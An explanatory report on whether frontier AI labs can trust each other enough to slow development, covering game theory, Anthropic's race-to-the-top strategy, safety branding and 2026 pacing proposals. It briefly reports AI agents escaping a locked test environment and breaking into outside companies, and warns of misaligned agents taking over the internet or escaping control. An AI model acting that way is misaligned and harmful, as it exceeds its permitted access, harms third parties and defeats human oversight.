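# AI safety and trust between rival developers: agreement among lab leaders or binding institutions

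## The question, the developers and the terms

The handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are called frontier developers, or labs. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. Leaders of several of these companies say that AI could cause grave harm, and that they would take more care if they could be sure their rivals would too. They disagree, with each other and with their critics, about what could give them that assurance.

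One influential claim is that safety is a coordination problem, not a matter of branding. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in late summer 2026, made a version of this claim in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He wrote that pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up) "requires unprecedented trust and coordination between the labs".

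"Branding" can mean two things here. The cynical meaning is that the companies' warnings are marketing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the usual versions of this claim: that the companies want to make their products sound powerful, draw attention away from present harms, or obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no stake in the industry share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future.

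That is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still treat safety as a brand in the other sense, as a quality of its own products that attracts customers and recruits. For many goods this incentive is enough. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes, for which nobody would pay much. The buyer bears much of the danger, so the maker of the safer car gains the sale. With frontier AI, much of the danger falls on people who did not buy the product. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Hugging Face would have been no safer if every other lab had behaved perfectly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's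 chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he acknowledged milder incidents at his own company.

So one company's good conduct cannot make the world safe. It also costs that company something, which is the other half of the claim.

### What care costs a developer

Testing a model before release delays the revenue from it and ties up engineers and chips that could be training its successor. Zarkesh, in a letter critical of Anthropic, credits the company with some large sacrifices of this sort, including delaying its next frontier pretraining run (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach. It also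 put off its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

Care can also reduce sales. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic reversed some of these choices, including its decision to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a provider keeps no record of what a customer sends to the model. Zarkesh counts that decision among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure.

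A delay matters more when rivals are close, and OpenAI and Anthropic are very close. In 2025 OpenAI had roughly three times Anthropic's revenue. Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that by early March 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was about $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks. At that rate, a lab that holds a model back for a month may lose its place in the market. Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

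A lab may still be able to move first. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a lab could stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. This would limit what it lost by going first. Coordination would still be necessary, since the pause would last only if rivals responded to it, and Irving concedes that a promise to act on their response is hard to keep. The lab would have to interpret ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

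### Two games with opposite lessons

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, so all may end up worse off than if they had acted together. In 2019, OpenAI described AI development this way, calling it a collective action problem. Each company might prefer to compete with safe systems, but many believe they can't because someone else would reach the market first. To cooperate, a company has to take proper precautions, but it can keep competing.

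Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers two models. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to joint defection. A lab in this position that knows for certain its rival will spend three more months on testing releases its own model at once, because it can capture the market in the meantime. If the rival were rushing, the lab would rush too, to avoid falling behind. Since the lab rushes in either case, trusting its rival doesn't change the outcome, and only a change in the rewards and penalties can.

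An assurance game looks similar from outside, but each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and defects only from fear that the other won't. A lab that learns of its rival's three months of testing is relieved and tests for three months too. It needed only reliable information about its rival to choose restraint.

Commentators tend to describe the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma; Axios called it a classic case. But according to OpenAI's 2019 paper, developers will take precautions more readily when they are confident that their competitors will do the same, which is how people behave in an assurance game. A lab head who says "we would slow down if the others did" is claiming to be in an assurance game. But a lab head in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to say this, since it does not commit them to anything and might persuade a rival to slow down.

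Nor does the game have to stay as it is. OpenAI's paper names five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, and trust is only one of them. The others all concern what a company stands to gain or lose:

- the benefits that all companies share when development goes safely;
- the harm that a company suffers if a rival breaks the standard (the less, the better);
- the advantage that a company gains by breaking it (again, the less, the better);
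- the damage that all of them suffer from an accident, for instance when the public loses faith in the whole industry.

The paper uses European rules on hazardous substances in electronics as an example of a case where a rival's breach does little harm. Manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that complied had little to fear from one that did not. If a rule takes away enough of the gain from cheating, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and trust begins to matter. The paper also describes how trust can spiral down or up. When one party loses trust and stops cooperating, it gives the next party a reason to stop, and growing trust can spread in the same way.

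### Three grounds for relying on a rival

In this report, trust means expecting another party to do as it said when one stands to lose if it does not. *The practice of trust* quotes a similar account from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who wrote in 1988 that to trust someone is to think the probability of helpful, or at least harmless, conduct is high enough to consider cooperating. This leaves open why the probability is high. A lab might rely on a rival because of the rival's character, its interests, or rules that would punish it for breaking its word.

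Character is the most familiar ground for trust. Zarkesh appeals to it when he writes that he is confident Amodei cares deeply about the world. But rivals judge each other's character badly. In a memo that leaked in March 2026, Amodei described many statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "straight up lies", Goldman reported. Zarkesh suspects bias. Anthropic justifies its own speed partly by saying that it cannot trust others to lead, so each more charitable judgement of OpenAI weakens that justification. Zarkesh came to regard his own earlier view of Altman as "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). Even an accurate judgement of a leader's character stops being a reason to trust the company once that leader is replaced.

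The political theorist Russell Hardin bases trust on interests rather than character. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he calls this "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. In Hardin's words, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". Predictable behaviour is not enough. In his example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on him to walk past the window at a fixed hour, but to trust him to do it, they would have had to believe that he walked with their interests in mind.

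Some philosophers object that Hardin's account of trust leaves out people who honor trust when they have nothing to gain, whose conduct only moral character seems to explain. Lawrence Becker objected that trust of Hardin's sort is just knowledge of other people and power over them, which Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, considers a serious oversimplification. The account is useful for the labs chiefly because it supplies a test, which is whether each lab values continuing its relationship with the others. OpenAI and Anthropic have at times run safety evaluations of each other's models, which is some sign that they do. But they sell to the same customers, and a lab that expects the race to end soon with a single winner has little reason to care about its standing with the losers. The small number of frontier developers is more encouraging, although they lack the close ties of the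 society Hardin (2004) described. In a very small, close society, he observed, members punish anyone who leaves the work to others, so moral and selfish motives for cooperating reinforce each other.

Rules can help others rely on a developer when they doubt both its character and its interests. The simplest case is a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the promiser would lose by breaking it. Most public promises about AI safety are not credible in this sense. Anthropic's safety framework, a document that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, once committed the company to hold back a model that it did not know how to make safe. In early 2026 Anthropic revised the document and dropped the promise to do so unilaterally. Anthropic had written the rule itself, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the old version.

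In *Constructing Mid-Range Theories of Trust* (2009), the political scientist Henry Farrell defines institutions broadly, as sets of rules that shape behaviour by informing people of the likely social consequences of what they do. His definition covers informal customs as well as laws. The dispute about AI calls for a narrower one: a standing set of rules, with someone to apply them, that binds whoever holds office. An institution in this sense goes further than an understanding between Altman and Amodei, which could lapse on the day either of them left.

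### Cooperation without trust

Rivals need rather little trust once they have institutions, according to Cook, Hardin and Levi (2005) in *Cooperation Without Trust?*. Business partners who do not trust each other can still trade, because the state enforces their contracts. An employer can give great responsibility to a worker whom it monitors. In a small community, people cooperate because they fear for their reputations. They even say that distrust may produce more cooperation than trust does, because people who distrust each other take the trouble to build safeguards. The American founders, for example, distrusted government and so designed one with checks and balances.

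Some such safeguards do not need a state. *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), a later collection edited by the same three scholars, describes the medieval Maghribi merchants, who traded over long distances under their own rules and procedures. A merchant who cheated stood to lose income, status and friends. The volume also includes field experiments in Kampala, Uganda, where researchers used games to find out why people cooperated more within their own ethnic group. They found that people cooperated because the group had norms and could punish those who ignored them, not because they liked fellow members more or thought them more competent. If the parallel holds, many lab leaders' shared concern about AI risk will not by itself make them dependable partners.

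This argument has limits. The book holds that trust may complement governing institutions but cannot replace them. James Walker and Elinor Ostrom, who reviewed the experimental evidence for the later volume, concluded that lasting cooperation has to rest on trust and reciprocity, and that incentives imposed from above sometimes get in the way. They also found that cooperation is especially fragile when the parties gain unequally from it. This applies to the labs because, as Zarkesh notes, any method of pacing will suit some of them better than others. He adds that even outside evaluators will leave ambiguities and judgement calls, on which each lab must trust the others to respect the spirit of the agreement. The contracts and courts in these examples also existed before people came to depend on them. There is no equivalent yet for the pace of AI development, and in November 2026 Amodei was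 still offering an early outline of what a law might contain.

There are four proposed remedies. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which competition from a careful company leads its rivals to match its safety practices. Zarkesh puts more weight on agreement among the labs and the people who lead them. A standards body run by the developers could set and enforce rules for its members, perhaps under a public regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and would have the law set the pace. One can hold more than one of these views, and Amodei's plan of September 2026 combines a step that Anthropic takes alone with others that need rivals and governments. The disagreement is about whether trust changes what a rival does, how the developers have treated each other and their own promises so far, whether outsiders can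 check a lab's conduct, and whether competition law allows rivals to agree to slow down.

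## Safety as one company's reputation and example

Of the four remedies, only a race to the top can be started by one company without waiting for a law or for a rival to sign an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei says that this theory led him and his colleagues to found Anthropic. He argues that a sizable number of companies and countries can build powerful AI, so much depends on how they build it. A careful company makes its own models safer, but the larger gain comes when others copy it. He hopes the whole industry will pose less risk than it would if Anthropic did not exist.

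Amodei says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to get the rest of the industry to adopt them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

### How an example spreads

The simplest route is publication. If Anthropic publishes a better way to shape a model's behaviour or prevent misuse, a rival can adopt it without repeating the research. The rival would often want the method anyway, since a model that reliably does what its developer intended is also easier to sell. But publishing a method does not give rivals a reason to use it if it is slow or expensive.

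Recruitment can supply that reason, and Amodei describes it in more detail than any other route. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many of them joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it. This plausibly works, because few people can do frontier research and a lab notices at once when it loses one of them, whereas an accident may never happen.

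Amodei names neither the company that changed nor the practice it adopted, so outsiders cannot check the story. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite a safety practice whether or not it mattered to them. The rival then overestimates how much recruits care. He still expects the effects to be good in most cases, since a company can adopt a real safeguard for a mistaken reason.

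Recruits can also damage a company's reputation for safety. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported his view that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. People who choose an employer for its safety can leave over safety too, so Anthropic faces some of the pressure it hopes to put on others.

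Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers, that a similar dynamic sometimes occurs. Corporate buyers have reasons to prefer a careful supplier, and he has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assures them that its models are less risky than its competitors'. But customers can also ask for less caution. The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to relax its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk", as the analyst Dubach (2026) recounts in *Two Anthropics*. Anthropic had to go to court against a customer to keep the bans, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction.

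Media praise for one company's safety practice embarrasses companies that lack it, and detailed media analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

Amodei concedes that all of this works better for the company in the lead. It can pull the others upward "with more force" because it has shown that its practices are compatible with commercial success, and because more people want to work there. But being ahead also accelerates the field, because rivals hurry to catch up. He calls this a real tension and says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it.

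Whether leading is worth the acceleration it causes depends on how much influence a company would lose by coming second. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz counts this against the strategy. He argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If Anthropic would have most of the same influence in second place, it gains little from the extra acceleration. Amodei doesn't estimate how much influence it would lose or how much acceleration it would avoid.

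### Whether rivals followed Anthropic or the regulators

The usual evidence for the race to the top is that Anthropic's rivals now have safety frameworks too. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three documents have a similar structure, but Dubach warns that this may reflect parallel development under similar regulatory pressure, which makes the race-to-the-top claim harder to test.

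The dates fit both explanations. Anthropic published its framework first, as we would expect if the other labs copied it. But the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework appeared only days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

Better evidence would come from what each company adopted and when. If governments caused the change, companies under the same government should have adopted similar rules whether or not they compete with Anthropic for staff, and those rules should contain roughly what officials requested. If Anthropic's example caused it, rivals should have copied features that no official asked for, and the labs that lost the most candidates to Anthropic should have acted first. The labs' own records of why people declined their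 offers would be the most direct test of Amodei's account. If rivals loosened their frameworks after Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause in February 2026, while the law stayed the same, that would suggest they had been following Anthropic, although commercial pressure might have led all the companies to loosen their commitments at the same time.

A more recent case favours Amodei. On 12 September 2026 he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Within hours Altman wrote that this was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same, as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. No law required it, and President Trump was publicly rejecting the idea of pacing that week, so fear of the White House is a poor explanation. But Altman had copied only a promise that day. The White House later advocated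 similar steps in its Accord on Super Intelligence, so Anthropic's example and White House pressure are again both possible causes of any adoption after that.

The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Dubach suggests comparing how quickly rivals adopt safety practices with how quickly frontier capabilities spread, and judges, from impression rather than measurement, that capabilities were spreading faster up to May 2026. This doesn't settle Amodei's claim, because safety practices could be spreading more slowly than capabilities and still be further along than they would have been without Anthropic.

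Cost probably matters more than either explanation allows. A lab can publish a framework or admit an evaluator without slowing its training, but delaying a finished model is much more expensive. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. A race to the top should therefore spread cheap, visible precautions well and expensive ones badly.

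### When safety becomes marketing

The recruits, customers and journalists in Amodei's account respond to what they believe about a company, so a reputation for safety is valuable even when the company's conduct is poor. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while neglecting the harm current chatbots do. She cites the chatbots' errors, and researchers have documented criminals using Claude in fraud schemes.

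Other evidence suggests that Anthropic cares about more than appearances. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms was expensive, and a company interested only in appearances would have had good reason to accept them. Dubach also points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger, and he declined both. In its filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its position on safety might bring "political backlash" and "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do things he greatly appreciates, and at other times disappoints him deeply.

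In July 2026 Anthropic released a television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions", made by the agency Mother. It opens on a burning house, then shows a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of gravestones, while voices ask questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Another voice asks who will hit the brakes if necessary.

Many of the responses were hostile. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire and had kept checking whether the account was fake. Sizov's Ukrainian report *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (2026) describes particular anger at the gravestones, which appeared to be those of Arlington National Cemetery. Some critics recognised an old technique, in which a brand accepts responsibility for its industry's harms to present itself as best able to repair them. But opinion was divided, and the headline of Nield's TechRadar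 article (2026) contrasts "profoundly beautiful" with "dystopian marketing slop". These were mostly social media remarks, many apparently from people in the technology industry, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary viewers thought.

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that the advertisement repeated a mistake that airlines had learned to avoid. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, carriers had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since each might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says that this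 convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe" for good. Gioino calls this "the problem of association", in which a company that keeps talking about safety leads people to associate its whole industry with danger.

She cites polls in support, including one in which Quinnipiac found that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes. But such polls do not isolate the effect of Anthropic's statements, and Amodei has argued that the public is negative about AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. The airline comparison is also limited, because an airline can be careful without mentioning it, whereas Amodei's race to the top depends on rivals and recruits knowing what Anthropic does. Gioino accepts that Amodei's warnings impressed engineers, safety researchers, investors and corporate buyers.

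By November 2026 Anthropic was losing part of that audience as well. On the 18th, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center's announcement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*, added that Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

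The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Geoffrey Irving, whose case for unilateral pauses appeared earlier, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They did not all sign for the same reason. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants AI development to slow down, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed it up. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, now runs another AI company.

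The signatories accuse Anthropic's rivals of racing too, but complain that Anthropic alone gains commercially and politically from presenting itself as the safe one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark went further and called Anthropic the "most guilty" of the AI companies. In the same release, his colleague Anthony Aguirre asked Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to support binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too.

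Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson defended the company in general terms, saying that it had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to that vision. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Most of Anthropic's early employees came from that community. If people in the community stop believing in the company, Amodei's best means of influencing rivals will be weaker.

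### When reputation is enough

Reputation keeps sellers honest when buyers can tell good quality from bad and bear the harm of a bad choice themselves, as with car brakes. Some kinds of AI safety meet both conditions. A business that uses a chatbot can see how often it gives false answers or reveals private data, bears the harm from these mistakes, and can change supplier.

Catastrophic risk is much harder for a buyer to observe, because a careless developer may have the same record as a careful one for years. Suppose one lab has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and another has a 0.2% chance. After five years, the careless lab has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careful lab about 99%. A customer who started with no idea which lab was which, and then saw one keep a clean record for five years, could be only about 52% confident that it was the careful one. People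 can learn more from near misses, but the public often depends on the developer to disclose them.

Buyers of an AI system also would not bear most of the harm it caused. Airlines are better placed to compete on safety, since passengers who choose a dangerous carrier risk their own lives and crashes make the news. But airlines chose not to compete on safety in their advertising. They discuss it in briefings that the law requires of every carrier, so no airline loses passengers by being the only one to mention it.

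Recruits come closer than customers to meeting both conditions. Once hired, they can see how a lab behaves, and many of them care about what happens to people outside it. But they have to choose a lab before they can see inside it, so they rely mostly on its reputation. Those who stay may acquire shares, and then they too gain when the company moves faster.

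## The case for agreement among the heads of the labs

When a precaution is expensive, a careful lab can take it for years without any rival following. Supporters of an agreement want the labs to take such precautions together so that none of them falls behind. Zarkesh argues for this from outside Anthropic, and several lab leaders now argue for some version of it too.

Supporters of this approach argue first that only a few people would have to agree. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the head of Meta's AI work could together slow most frontier AI development in the United States. A small group also discourages free-riding. If one of the five companies left, the others would probably stop cooperating too, so it couldn't expect to race ahead while they stayed slow.

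The heads of the labs also understand what they would be restraining. In September 2026 Altman wrote that older safety frameworks dealt mainly with releasing finished models and neglected their development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*. Outsiders would struggle to predict which runs those will be.

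Lab heads can also act faster than legislators, since a chief executive can stop a training run in a day, while a law may take years. Altman said in the same posts that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or a competition-law exemption before it began.

The heads of the labs say they cannot slow down alone. Favaro and Clark, two Anthropic writers whose essay began the year's debate, argue that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead and achieve little else. Irving disputes this, as described earlier, but even he thinks a lone pause would last only if rivals responded.

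### From Anthropic's June essay to OpenAI's November proposal

In May 2023, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. They also wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems, as The Decoder reported. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense at that time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks the models provide rich evidence about what can go wrong, so researchers could make good use of extra time.

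In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

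Favaro and Clark caution that these gains depend on how much the starting code can be improved, so the gains don't show how much faster real training would become. But they think that AI systems might eventually design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that people might lose control of the result.

They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. That would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

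Anthropic's own undertaking was conditional. Favaro and Clark wrote that if the means of checking existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This was weaker than a promise, and nobody had yet built the means of checking. The company did promise to research them and to organise conversations with policymakers and other labs. Quartz reported that Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

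OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing only days earlier. That timing might suggest a publicity campaign, but a company about to sell shares also has good reason not to tell investors that it might stop its main work.

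On 17 June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the G7 leaders at a private lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. They called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China. Altman asked for an international forum to establish accepted testing standards. They were asking governments to act, and as far as outsiders know, no lab promised to slow down. Most of the public information comes from an anonymous source and OpenAI's briefing, so it is hard to tell how much the three men agreed on.

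The escape of OpenAI's agents, disclosed in July, alarmed people across the industry. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and several of his co-founders among the signatories. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

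The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

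The signatories endorsed the ability to slow down but promised nothing, and most of them could not have bound their employers. Their support still matters because the heads of the labs would depend on them to carry out an agreement, and the signatories would be the first to notice if their own company broke it.

By early September OpenAI was looking for somebody to slow the race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Three days later, on 12 September, Amodei published a plan. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, and he committed Anthropic to only one of them:

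- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei endorsed this but could not promise it, since it depends on other companies and, in part, on government help with competition law.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. This was a recommendation to governments.

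The steps can happen in a different order. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Within days, Altman and Musk had both said publicly that AI development needed to slow down, as Huamani and Chan reported. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's new safety cases added some substance to his words. Musk only expressed an opinion, which does not commit SpaceXAI to anything.

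On 30 November the two leading rivals published again, a few hours apart. Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced two measures Anthropic would take alone. First, it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Second, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

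In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on a limit to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits a week earlier, with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure.

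Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. This is close to a promise, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. A rival therefore could not tell when OpenAI would have to stop.

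The two proposals would also affect the labs' ranking differently. Under Amodei's speed limit, everyone advances at a similar rate and the leader stays in front. Under Altman and Brockman's thresholds, the leader has to stop first, and the others may race to the same threshold. Leading labs should therefore prefer a speed limit, and trailing labs should prefer thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that either company might accept either rule, but for a developer much further back, whether joining is worthwhile could depend on which rule is chosen.

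The firmest promises in this sequence are ones a lab can carry out alone: the evaluators, OpenAI's safety cases, and Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait. The joint limits were still proposals in early December. Supporters of an agreement can fairly reply that agreements begin with steps that require sacrifice. A six-week delay is better evidence that Anthropic prefers restraint than its leaders' signatures on a letter, since a company that merely wanted its rivals to slow down would have signed the letter and kept to its schedule.

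### Developers who stay outside

The main objection is that other developers would not join and would overtake those who did. Favaro and Clark take this seriously, writing that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

Meta may be the easiest outsider to bring into an agreement. Its chief scientist signed the July statement, and another of its AI leaders, Alex Wang, attended the lunch at the G7 summit. But neither act commits Meta to slow down.

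Developers of open-weight models are harder to include in an agreement. They publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. An agreement could restrain the developer's next model but not the copies already in use. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American labs and officials fear that slowing down would give China the lead, according to Axios.

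Axios also reported that China's open-weight models were closing the gap. But comparing released models can understate a lab's lead, because labs don't release all their models. According to Nolan, one of the two OpenAI models that escaped in July was an internal research prototype.

Some advocates of open models object to the aim itself. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, who proposes that if a lab wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. Howard argues that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but this is true only until another lab uses the model to build a better one. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, has a stronger complaint that Anthropic was unfairly asking for the power to slow AI development while using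 its own best model to speed up its research. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November addresses only a small part of this complaint.

### How long a lead lasts

A simple calculation shows how long a coalition could slow down before outsiders caught up. Suppose the coalition is L months ahead, meaning the best outsider would need L months at its present pace to reach the coalition's current position. If the coalition slows to a fraction k of the outsider's pace, it makes k months' progress for each month's progress the outsider makes. The gap therefore shrinks by 1 − k months each month, and the lead is gone after L/(1 − k) months.

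The table assumes a lead of three months, purely for illustration.

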